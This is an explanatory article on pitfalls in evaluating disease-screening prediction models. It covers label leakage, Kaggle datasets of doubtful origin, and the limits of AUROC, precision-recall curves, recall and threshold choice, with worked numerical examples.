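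Hossain and colleagues therefore ran their analysis two ways. For the main results, they removed the measurements and drugs that define each disease from the inputs used to predict it. For diabetes, these were A1c, fasting glucose, diabetes drugs and insulin. For hypertension, they were blood pressure readings and drugs that lower blood pressure, and for cardiovascular disease, any recorded history of it. They then put this information back to see how much the scores rose.

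| Model | AUROC without label-defining information | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|
| CardioMeta | 0.839 | 0.899 |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.836 | 0.900 |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 0.832 | 0.902 |
| Simple neural network | 0.809 | 0.881 |

These figures are averages over the three diseases. Each of the seven models tested both ways had an AUROC between 0.060 and 0.072 higher in the easier comparison than in the stricter one. CardioMeta ranked first in the stricter comparison and LightGBM in the easier one, but the margins are small compared with the uncertainty, so the change of order does not mean much.

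This kind of leakage can probably raise AUROC by more than the gain seen here. A model given every item in the label's definition could reconstruct the label almost perfectly and reach an AUROC close to 1. The models reached only 0.90, so they either lacked some of those items or used them poorly.

The stricter analysis may also not have removed everything it should have. CardioMeta first condenses a person's data into a single summary, from which it predicts all three diseases. A1c is a legitimate predictor of hypertension but not of diabetes, so the model would have to either leave A1c out of the summary or use a separate summary for each disease. The paper doesn't explain which approach it took. Medication and medical history also formed one of the most influential groups of predictors for cardiovascular disease, and doctors may have prescribed some of those drugs because of that disease.

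Whether a measurement leaks the outcome depends on what the model is meant to predict. Today's A1c would leak whether a person has diabetes now, but it is a sensible predictor of who will develop diabetes over the next five years.

### Data of unknown origin

The survey datasets came from real people, interviewed by a known organisation in a known year. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model*, investigated two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, for which nobody could confirm these facts. Both are on Kaggle, a website where users share datasets.

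The researchers checked the datasets for nine details about data provenance, meaning where data came from and how they were collected. These details come from TRIPOD+AI, a version of the TRIPOD reporting guideline that covers machine learning. According to QUT (2026), the Australian university where the study's lead author works, the datasets included none of the nine and had no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

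Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, reports in *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* that the datasets also contained thousands of duplicated observations and very few missing values. Real health data usually have many gaps. In the telephone survey used by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, 42.9% of the 2022 respondents lacked at least one item. Papers that used the stroke dataset also gave conflicting accounts of its origin. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, while another named electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

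This does not prove that anyone invented the patients. But if a computer program generated the records, cross-validation would measure how well a model had recovered the program's rules, and simple rules would produce a high score. The labels may also be unreliable. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers that appear to rely on fingerprint images that never came with blood type information.

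Gibson and colleagues found 125 published prediction studies based on the two Kaggle datasets. They found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that the studies came from 32 countries and that researchers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools. Two of these, both stroke calculators, were still online. About 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations.

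The evidence of clinical use is limited but worrying. Retraction Watch mentions one paper whose model was planned for use in an Indonesian hospital and another whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. These statements don't show how many patients the models have assessed or whether any were harmed.

Eighty-six review articles have cited the models, helping the results spread. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, told Retraction Watch that this has "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. For example, *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* (2024), which may or may not be one of the 86, included ten studies based on Kaggle data and only three based on electronic health records.

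Researchers then cite a dataset's popularity as a reason to keep using it. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper, an author replied by citing 25 others that had used the same data. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers justified using the stroke dataset in a new preprint by saying that more than 100 papers had used it, a figure they took from the research that had exposed the problem.

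Kaggle has been criticised for relying on its users to describe where their data come from. In response, a spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site, but are for benchmarking and development and should not serve as primary evidence for medical research or decisions. The spokesperson added that the two datasets did not break its terms of service. Allowing synthetic data for practising and comparing methods is reasonable, but the defence would be stronger if the datasets' pages made clear whether the data were synthetic.

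By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles that used the datasets (about 6%), according to QUT's latest count. Later that month, Retraction Watch reported that the stroke dataset was still online and that researchers were still training models on it. Kaggle did remove a different stroke dataset, a collection of facial photographs that included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke. Barnett had complained for months that this dataset was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle acted only after a dental journal objected that it contained the journal's copyrighted images.

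Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out how common the problem is. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes another Kaggle dataset, a collection of unverified photographs of children from websites about autism, that was used in more than 90 papers.

Researchers can use data of uncertain origin honestly if they limit their claims. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* (2026) states that its authors could not confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients. They therefore treat the dataset only as a benchmark for comparing methods.

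### Checks that expose each fault

None of these faults shows up in an AUROC, but someone who has the data and knows how the disease is diagnosed can find most of them fairly easily.

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Copied records | Count identical rows before splitting the data. Put all copies in the same fold and see whether the score falls. |
| Oversampling before the split | Compare the number of test cases with the number of real cases in the dataset. Shuffle the labels, then repeat the oversampling and everything after it. The AUROC should be about 0.5. |
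| Predictors that follow from the diagnosis | Ask when each predictor becomes known, and whether an undiagnosed person would have it. Retrain without the doubtful ones. |
| Predictors that define the label | Compare the list of predictors with the definition of a case. Retrain without any item that appears in both. |
| Unknown origin | Find out who collected the data, from whom, when, where and why. Trace the file back to that source. |

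Shuffling the labels before oversampling can reveal leakage because the artificial cases are then made from the shuffled labels. If near-copies of the same record land in both the training and test data, a model can match them, and the AUROC stays above 0.5 even though the labels are random. Readers who have only the paper can add up the people with the disease in its two-by-two table. If the total is higher than the number the researchers recruited, some of those cases are artificial.

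Testing each predictor on its own can show where to look for leakage. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUROC is the average of its recall and specificity. A drug taken by 90% of people with the disease and 2% of everyone else would score 0.94 by itself, which is a good reason to check whether doctors prescribe it to treat that disease. Some legitimate predictors are strong, so a high score is only a reason to look more closely. Leakage is still possible when every predictor scores low, because several that each weakly reflect a diagnosis can together raise the model's score.

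The question of timing is the most useful one for chronic disease, but answering it requires dated records. FIND-AF 2.0 could use earlier diagnoses as predictors because the records showed that they came before the atrial fibrillation diagnosis it was trained to predict. Many public datasets have no such dates. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) reviewed 169 studies of artificial intelligence for kidney disease. Sixty used the same 400-case dataset or a direct copy, and another ten used other public benchmarks. All 70 only detected current disease. The studies that predicted future disease used sources such as patient registries and groups of people followed over time.

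## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

Even when the data pass all these checks, an AUROC of 0.85 measures only how well the model ranks people by risk, and it depends partly on which people the dataset contains. It does not mean the model is right about 85% of people, or that 85% of the people it flags have the disease.

### From thresholds to a curve

Someone must choose a threshold before a model can flag anyone, and each threshold gives its own recall and specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags, or 1 minus specificity.

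Suppose a model scores six people. The two with the disease score 0.9 and 0.4, and the four without it score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold flags them one at a time:

| Threshold | Newly flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 | Case scoring 0.9 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | Non-case scoring 0.6 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.35 | Case scoring 0.4 | 100% | 25% |
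| 0.25 | Non-case scoring 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.15 | Non-case scoring 0.2 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.05 | Non-case scoring 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

The curve goes up whenever the next person is a case and right whenever they are a non-case. Each step to the right is 0.25 wide because there are four non-cases. The first of these steps is at height 0.5 and the other three are at height 1, so the area under the curve is 0.25 × (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.875.

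Counting pairs gives the same answer. Two cases and four non-cases make eight pairs. The case scoring 0.9 outranks all four non-cases and the case scoring 0.4 outranks three, so the model ranks 7 of the 8 pairs correctly, or 0.875. The two methods agree because the height of the curve at each step to the right is the share of cases that outscore that non-case. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the general formula:

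AUROC = (1 / *PN*) Σ Σ [ 1(*s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ) + ½ · 1(*s*ᵢ = *s*ⱼ) ]

Here *P* is the number of cases and *N* is the number of non-cases. The sums run over every case *i* and every non-case *j*, and *s* is a person's score. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Same ranking, different risks

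AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model halved all six, the cases would score 0.45 and 0.2, and the non-cases 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The same seven pairs would be in the right order, so AUROC would still be 0.875. But the model would now put one person's risk at 45% instead of 90%, and those figures cannot both be right.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then have estimates below the level at which doctors advise more extensive surgery.

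Less obvious distortions in predicted risk can also leave AUROC unchanged. Baygin and colleagues simulated 5,000 people and gave them three sets of predicted risks, one accurate, one too cautious and one too extreme. AUROC was 0.825 for all three. Someone with a true risk of 88% would get 73% from the cautious set and 98% from the extreme one. Checking whether predicted risks are accurate requires a separate test of calibration.

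### Rare diseases and easy comparisons

Prevalence alone does not change AUROC. If each of the four non-cases above became ten people with the same score, 70 of the 80 pairs would be in the right order, so AUROC would still be 0.875 even though prevalence would drop from 33% to 5%. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the positive predictive value would fall from 50% to 9%, because the model would flag ten non-cases instead of one.

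Case mix, the make-up of the tested population, does change AUROC. Suppose half the non-cases are older people with several risk factors, who are hard to tell from the cases, and the AUROC against them is 0.70. The other half are young adults, and the AUROC against them is 0.98. Because AUROC is an average over pairs, the total is

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.84

With nine young adults for every older non-case, the AUROC would be 0.95, even though the model is the same. For a programme that invites only older people, the relevant figure is 0.70.

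Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested two ways of adding non-cases to the data for a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Adding non-cases at random left AUROC unchanged, while adding copies of the lowest-scoring non-case raised it. Researchers who enlarge a dataset may well add non-cases that are easy to classify, which can make it seem that the rarity of the disease raised the AUROC.

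In chronic disease, much of this effect comes from age. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs*, a study of hypertension in Chile's national health survey, reports an AUROC of 0.890 overall but only 0.74 to 0.76 within each of three age bands. The model must therefore have correctly ranked more than 89% of the pairs from different bands, many of which would have paired an older person with hypertension and a younger person without it.

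The paper argues that the overall result is not an artefact of age, because a model without age still reached 0.864. Other traits change with age and can partly stand in for it, which weakens this argument. The lower figures within age bands show how hard the task is when everyone is of a similar age, and the paper is right that they do not show that the model is faulty.

Other studies also found that AUROC varied with the patients included. They often report the C statistic, which equals AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites an analysis of a coronary heart disease model in which the C statistic rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. The paper also examined QRISK2, a British cardiovascular risk score, in 364 general practices. The C statistic was lower in practices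 with older patients and more smokers, perhaps because those patients were more alike or because the risk factors had different effects there. In *Development, validation and comparison of multivariable risk scores*, a study of stroke in half a million Chinese adults, AUROC fell when the researchers excluded people aged 30 to 54.

So a lower AUROC in a new population does not necessarily mean that the model has got worse. *Model-Based ROC Curve* describes a way to check. Researchers use the model's predicted risks for the new patients to calculate the ROC curve they would expect if those risks were accurate, then compare it with the curve from the patients' actual outcomes. If the expected curve is equally low, case mix can explain the fall. A clear gap between the two curves indicates that the predicted risks are wrong.

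### Thresholds no programme would use

AUROC includes thresholds at which the model flags 80% of healthy people. A programme with only enough recorders or blood tests for a tenth of its population would never use those thresholds, yet they count towards AUROC as much as the ones the programme might choose.

Two models can therefore have the same AUROC and be of very different use. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two models that both had an AUROC of 0.8. One was better at placing cases near the top of the ranking, and the other was better at keeping them away from the bottom. Their score distributions imply the following recall:

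| False positive rate | Model that is better near the top | Model that is better near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 34% |
| 50% | 84% | 94% |

If the programme must limit false alarms to 10% of healthy people, the first model detects far more disease. The second might be preferable if the follow-up test is cheap and harmless.

One proposed remedy is the partial AUROC, which measures the area under only part of the curve. Richardson and colleagues recommend it when the highest scores matter most, and they calculate it up to a false positive rate of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because the acceptable false positive rate depends on prevalence and recall, so the harms and benefits of the decision don't justify a fixed cut-off. If a programme already knows roughly how many people it can test, reporting results at the thresholds it is considering is simpler.

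### Age alone and existing scores

Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUROC is high enough by itself to make a model useful. An AUROC of 0.80 could be impressive for one disease, while for another, ranking patients by age might do as well. Researchers can check by calculating the AUROC of age alone on the same patients, and they should do the same for any risk score that doctors already use. An AUROC from another study is a poor substitute, because a difference in case mix could give two equally good models different AUROCs.

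In the hypertension study, as its title indicates, three easily obtained facts about a person predicted nearly as well as 54 inputs. In the heart attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, 15 simple answers came within about 0.02 of the AUROC achieved with 37 predictors. A clinic might reasonably prefer the shorter list because it would have less information to collect and fewer missing values to handle.

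How much a new model improves on an existing score can vary between groups. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* used English health records. Among adults under 70, age and sex alone gave a C statistic of about 0.80, and the fullest models reached about 0.89 for women and 0.93 for men. An existing score, COVID-AGE, achieved 0.91 and 0.92. Among older people, the full model had a clearer advantage, scoring 0.78 for women and 0.76 for men, against 0.70 and 0.68 for COVID-AGE. Comparing the new model only with age and sex would have made it look valuable for everyone, even though it offered almost no improvement over COVID-AGE for people under 70.

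### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers argue that AUROC is misleading for rare diseases and recommend the precision-recall curve instead, which plots positive predictive value (precision) against recall at every threshold. Researchers often estimate the area under this curve (AUPRC) with average precision, which is the mean of the positive predictive values recorded each time the threshold, as it is lowered, reaches another case.

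In the six-person example, the positive predictive value is 1 at the first case and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. With ten times as many non-cases, the second value falls to 2/12 and average precision to 0.58, while AUROC stays at 0.875. In a larger simulation, Baygin and colleagues lowered prevalence from 50% to 1% without changing the spread of scores in either group. AUROC stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Ranking people at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, so 0.354 would be poor at 50% prevalence but is very good at 1%.

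The argument for the AUPRC is that it reflects how many of the people flagged are false alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe a point on an ROC curve where a model catches 500 of 1,000 cases and flags 16% of non-cases. With 1,000 non-cases, the model raises 160 false alarms, and about three quarters of the people flagged have the disease. With 10,000 non-cases, it raises 1,600 false alarms, and only about a quarter of those flagged have the disease. The ROC curve is the same in both situations. In *ESR Essentials* (2025), Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues advise radiologists that the AUPRC is "far more informative" than AUROC about real-world performance when prevalence is low.

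AUROC and AUPRC can also favour different models. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search for short genes, using data in which fewer than 1% of the candidates were real. The program with the best AUROC (0.886) had an AUPRC of 0.054, while the one with the best AUPRC (0.106) had an AUROC of 0.772. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that the rankings can differ only when the models' curves cross. If one model is at least as good at every threshold, it ranks first on both measures.

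McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. If *t* is a threshold placed at the score of a randomly chosen case, then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [ FPR(*t*) / share flagged(*t*) ]

where FPR is the false positive rate. At high thresholds the model flags few people, so dividing by the share flagged gives mistakes there more weight. Suppose a model ranks eight people, and the two cases come second and sixth. Moving the first case up one place and moving the second case up one place both raise AUROC from 0.58 to 0.67. The first change raises average precision from 0.42 to 0.67, but the second raises it only to 0.45.

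Whether this extra weight is desirable depends on what the model is for, not on how rare the disease is. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for early screening because missed cases are harmful and the threshold is likely to be low. That reasoning does not fit every programme. FIND-AF 2.0, for example, flagged only the top tenth of the population, which makes the upper part of the ranking more important. Once a programme has fixed its threshold, the only ranking mistakes that affect who gets tested are those that put a case below it and a non-case above it, and neither area measures these mistakes separately.

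McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which the disease is more common, because more of their members have high scores. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. At each step, they tried 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the best. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking in the higher-prevalence group but worsened it in the other, while choosing by AUROC improved both. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias towards the higher-prevalence group tended to grow with the difference between them.

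The AUPRC also has practical limitations. Richardson and colleagues showed that AUPRCs from different datasets are not comparable, even after subtracting the prevalence or dividing by it. An AUPRC from a study that recruited equal numbers of sick and healthy people is therefore a poor guide to performance in a general population. *Resolving power* adds that the precision-recall curve is imprecise in small, unbalanced samples, and many chronic disease datasets are both small and unbalanced.

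Critics of the AUPRC are right that a disease's rarity does not inflate AUROC, but readers do often take a high AUROC to mean few false alarms, as the AUPRC's supporters say. The AUPRC corrects that mistake only indirectly, because it also averages over thresholds. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* calls the AUPRC essential, yet accepts that a clinician needs the positive predictive value at the chosen threshold. For a screening programme, calculating that value at the prevalence expected among the people invited shows directly what share of positive results would be false alarms.

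### A review of 32 performance measures

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) assesses 32 measures by two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with the wrong risks cannot, on average, score better than one with the correct risks. Recall fails this criterion because a model can reach 100% by giving everyone a high risk. Second, a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the harms of false positives and missed cases.

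Seventeen measures meet both criteria and 14 meet one. The F1 score, which combines recall and positive predictive value, meets neither. The 2024 preprint gives the breakdown:

| What the measures assess | Number that meet both criteria | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1 of 3 | AUROC |
| Accuracy of predicted risks | 6 of 6 | Calibration plot |
| Overall closeness of risks to outcomes | 7 of 9 | Plot of the risks given to cases and to non-cases |
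| Correct classification at a threshold | 0 of 11 | None essential |
| Value for decisions | 3 of 3 | Net benefit across a range of thresholds |

Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives, with each false positive weighted by the harm of acting on it. AUPRC and partial AUROC fail the second criterion because they reflect the consequences of errors only indirectly, without an explicit weight for each kind of error.

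An improper measure can get worse when a model's risk estimates improve, as accuracy did in a test of the ADNEX model on 894 women. The model underestimated the risk of cancer, and when Van Calster and colleagues corrected the estimates, more women moved above the 10% threshold for extensive surgery. The model then caught about 13 more cancers but raised about 105 more false alarms, so accuracy, the share of women classified correctly, fell from 79% to 69%. A 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation. On that basis, the extra cancers found roughly balanced the extra false alarms, so net benefit hardly changed, from 0.443 to 0.444. AUROC stayed at 0.911.

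These recommendations are expert judgement, and other experts disagree. Klontzas and colleagues, writing four months earlier, strongly recommend the F1 score over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues advise against both measures. They accept recall as a descriptive measure if the study also reports specificity, but do not consider it essential. A screening study that reports only AUROC and recall therefore includes one of the four items they recommend.

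## What does a recall figure mean for the people screened?

Screening studies usually report recall alongside AUROC. Unlike AUROC, recall depends on the threshold for flagging someone, and a programme that flags everyone has a recall of 100%. A recall of 85% therefore means little unless the study also reports the specificity and the share of people flagged.

### One model at six thresholds

Smith, Criminisi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling health risks using neural network ensembles*, used US health survey data to train a model that recognises people with at least one of nine common conditions, such as hypertension, diabetes and arthritis. In the test data, 60.5% of people had at least one. The model's recall could be anything from 36% to 100%, depending on the threshold:

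| Threshold | Share flagged | Recall | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 92% | 31% | 67% |
| 0.31 | 75% | 87% | 43% | 70% |
| 0.47 | 50% | 64% | 72% | 78% |
| 0.50 | 46% | 60% | 76% | 79% |
| 0.66 | 25% | 36% | 91% | 87% |

The last column gives the positive predictive value, although Smith and colleagues label it "true positive rate", which usually means recall. In the top row, where the model flags everyone, the figure equals the prevalence, as a positive predictive value would.

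The model caught 87% of the cases when it flagged 75% of people, only 12 points better than picking the same number at random, which would catch about 75%. When it flagged only a quarter of people, its recall was 36%. Because most people in this survey had at least one condition, even a perfect model that flagged a quarter of them could have caught only 41% of the cases.

### Ten thousand adults

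Suppose a model has a recall of 85% and a specificity of 70%, and a programme uses it on 10,000 adults with no known diagnosis, 500 of whom (5%) have the disease. The model catches 425 cases and misses 75. It also flags 2,850 of the 9,500 people without the disease. The programme therefore has to offer a confirmatory test to 3,275 people, about a third of those screened, and only 13% of them have the disease.

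With the same recall and specificity, the results look very different at other prevalences:

| Per 10,000 people | 1% prevalence | 5% prevalence | 35% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 85 | 425 | 2,975 |
| Cases missed | 15 | 75 | 525 |
| Healthy people flagged | 2,970 | 2,850 | 1,950 |
| Positive predictive value | 2.8% | 13% | 60% |
| Confirmatory tests per case found | 36 | 8 | 1.7 |

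A prevalence of 35% is plausible in a study sample if the researchers recruited extra cases or drew participants from a specialist clinic. The positive predictive value of 60% would be correct for that sample, but it would be much lower in the general population, where the disease is less common.

The general formula is

positive predictive value = (recall × prevalence) / [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

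For rare diseases, specificity affects the positive predictive value much more than recall does. At 5% prevalence, raising recall from 85% to 100% would raise it only from 13% to 15%. The model would need a specificity of about 95.5% to reach a positive predictive value of 50% with a recall of 85%.

The table assumes that recall and specificity do not change with prevalence. In practice they may, because case mix affects them just as it affects AUROC. A specialist clinic's patients, for example, may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

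Studies also report the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who do not have the disease. Among the 10,000 adults it is 98.9%, which can sound more reassuring than it should because 95% of them did not have the disease to begin with. *Socio-behavioral determinants of undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in middle-aged adults* reports a negative predictive value of 93% and suggests that people with low predicted risk may safely defer glucose testing. That is hard to accept because the model's recall was 65.5%, meaning it missed about a third of the cases. There were also so few cases that the 95% interval for recall ran from 46% to 82%.

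### Four ways to set a threshold

Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DIASENTINEL*, trained a language model on one hospital's records to estimate a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. Of 4,982 patients kept out of training, 300 (6%) developed it. Their results allow a comparison of four rules for setting the threshold:

| Rule | Patients flagged | Recall | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
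|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default score of 0.5 | 875 (18%) | 47% | 84% | 16% |
| Youden's index | 1,619 (32%) | 63% | 69% | 12% |
| Recall of at least 90% in the validation data | 2,803 (56%) | 84% | 45% | 9% |
| Capacity for 750 tests | 750 (15%) | 44% | 87% | 17% |

The second and third rows follow from the number of patients in each of the system's risk tiers and the share who developed diabetes. A hospital that could test only 750 of these patients would end up with the threshold in the last row, though Shueh and colleagues chose it for another reason. The AUROC is 0.737 in every row.

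Much machine-learning software uses a threshold of 0.5 unless the researcher changes it. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), this default is well justified if the two kinds of error are equally harmful and the model is correctly specified. Screening rarely meets the first condition, because missing a case usually does more harm than an unnecessary blood test. For the model in the table, a score of 0.5 also did not mean a 50% risk, because its raw scores averaged 21% although only 6% of patients developed diabetes. Resampling the training data can distort scores in the same way.

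When a disease is rare, few people have a risk above 50%, so even an accurate model may flag almost nobody. In *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025) trained models for three conditions on data from 2,468 people. The random forest's recall was 63% for hypertension (prevalence 38%), 37% for diabetes (26%) and 0% for peripheral artery disease (4%), a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Its accuracy for peripheral artery disease was still 96%, because nearly everyone was free of the disease.

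Recall does not depend on false positives, so an increase in them cannot explain the falling recall, although Rogers and colleagues name it as the main cause. False positives also did not increase, since specificity rose to 100%. A threshold left at 0.5 is a likelier explanation. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) found that 0.5 generally gave the lowest recall of the thresholds it compared.

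*SweetDeep* (2025), which describes a wearable device for diabetes screening, defends the default threshold because moving it lowers accuracy. At a threshold of 40%, recall was 83% and specificity 78%. At 60%, they were 69% and 89%. Among the 10,000 adults, the 40% threshold would find about 69 more cases than the 60% threshold and raise about 1,000 more false alarms. Accuracy would be much lower because it counts all errors equally, but a programme might consider 14 or 15 extra blood tests worthwhile to find one more person with diabetes.

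**Youden's index** is recall plus specificity minus 1, and researchers often choose the threshold that makes it largest. That threshold corresponds to the point on the ROC curve with the greatest vertical distance above the diagonal line that represents guessing (*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, 2026). Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that the index treats a missed case and a false positive as equally bad only when half the population has the disease.

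Among the 10,000 adults, one percentage point of recall is 5 people with the disease, and one point of specificity is 95 people without it. Giving those points equal weight therefore treats one missed case as equal to 19 false alarms. That number is (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, so it would be 3 at a prevalence of 25% and 99 at 1%.

Smits accepts that this weighting can suit screening, where a positive result may lead only to a doctor's appointment, but objects to using it by default. Lung cancer, for example, was more common in men than in women, so the index would weight a missed case differently for each sex, although an oncologist would hardly agree that the harm differs in that way.

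If a model's predicted risks are accurate, this weighting puts the threshold at about the prevalence. Shueh and colleagues' threshold was 5.6%, close to the 6.0% of patients who developed diabetes. Doctors might choose a very different threshold. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* compared thresholds for starting treatment to prevent blood clots. Youden's index gave a threshold of 0.9%, which flagged 35% of patients, while a survey of physicians gave an average of 5.4%, which flagged fewer than 4%. The physicians disagreed widely, so their average is only a rough guide.

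Requiring a **minimum recall** limits how many cases a programme misses, but not how many false alarms it accepts. Finding the last few cases can add many false alarms. Lian, Zhou and Qin (2026), in *Evidential Reasoning Advances Interpretable Real-World Disease Screening*, tested a model on retinal images. Its specificity was 73% at a recall of 95% and 59% at a recall of 99%. Among the 10,000 adults, increasing recall from 95% to 99% would find 20 more cases and produce nearly 1,300 more false alarms, or about 64 for each extra case.

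A screening tool set to a high minimum recall may also save little work. The threshold in *Tri-Reader* (2026), a system for examining lung scans, kept 95% of the cancers but sent 72% of all candidate nodules on to the next stage.

Wang, Lian and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine Learning for Depression Screening and Intervention* that screening should put recall ahead of specificity. However, their own model had lower recall (75%) than specificity (77%).

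A clinic that can test a quarter of its patients can rank them all by predicted risk and test the top quarter, much as FIND-AF 2.0 flagged the top tenth. The workload is then predictable, and recall depends on how many of the patients with the disease rank in that quarter. This rule selects patients by rank alone, however high or low their actual risk. If missing cases is very harmful, it may be better to increase capacity.

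Ignoring testing capacity can be worse. Suppose the clinic serving the 10,000 adults can do only 1,000 tests but uses the threshold that flags 3,275 people. If it tests them in no particular order, it will find about 130 of the 500 cases, or 26%, even though the model's recall is 85%. Testing the people with the highest scores first would find more cases.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

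Choosing the threshold on the test patients inflates the result, as tuning on them does. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, using a questionnaire on which higher scores indicate more severe depression. They combined data on 44,503 people from 100 studies, of whom 4,541 (10%) had major depression, and treated them as a complete population. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes and used Youden's index to choose a cutoff in each sample.

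Choosing the cutoff after seeing the data overstated recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Specificity stayed within one point of the true value. Fixing the cutoff in advance avoided the overstatement of recall.

Recall is affected more than specificity because there are fewer cases. A sample of 100 people contains about 10 with depression, so moving one of them across the cutoff changes recall by 10 points, while moving one of the other 90 changes specificity by about 1 point. Choosing the cutoff with the highest total of recall and specificity therefore tends to favor one at which recall happens to be high. Small samples are common in this field. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies in which the median study had 194 people and about 20 cases.

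Liu and colleagues chose the threshold for their undiagnosed diabetes model by maximising the F1 score on the test set itself. Their recall of 70% is therefore not fully independent of that choice, but the inflation is probably small because the test set has 686 cases.

*Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, advises choosing the threshold on training data alone. *Tree-Based Machine Learning for Diagnostic Classification of Dengue Fever* did this with cross-validated predictions from the training set. Youden's index was about 0.35 in the training data and 0.36 to 0.37 in the test data, so the training figure showed no sign of inflation.

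Even a properly chosen threshold may not achieve the intended recall. Shueh and colleagues set one threshold to catch at least 90% of cases in the validation data, but it caught only about 84% of cases in the full held-out group. A hospital relying on the 90% figure would expect to miss at most one case in ten but would miss about one in six.

### Who counts as a case

Recall also depends on how researchers decide who has the disease. Wang and colleagues counted anyone who scored 10 or more on a questionnaire about depressive symptoms as a case, and 37% of the test set met that threshold. Of the people the model flagged, 65% had reached that score. This figure, the positive predictive value, does not show how many would be diagnosed with depression after a clinical interview.

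Health records and surveys often have the opposite problem, because they can count people with the disease as healthy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns that a negative label for an untested patient may record "absence of testing rather than absence of disease". *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design* (2026) reports that, in the 2017–2018 US health survey, about 21% of people whose haemoglobin A1c was in the diabetic range said they had never been diagnosed.

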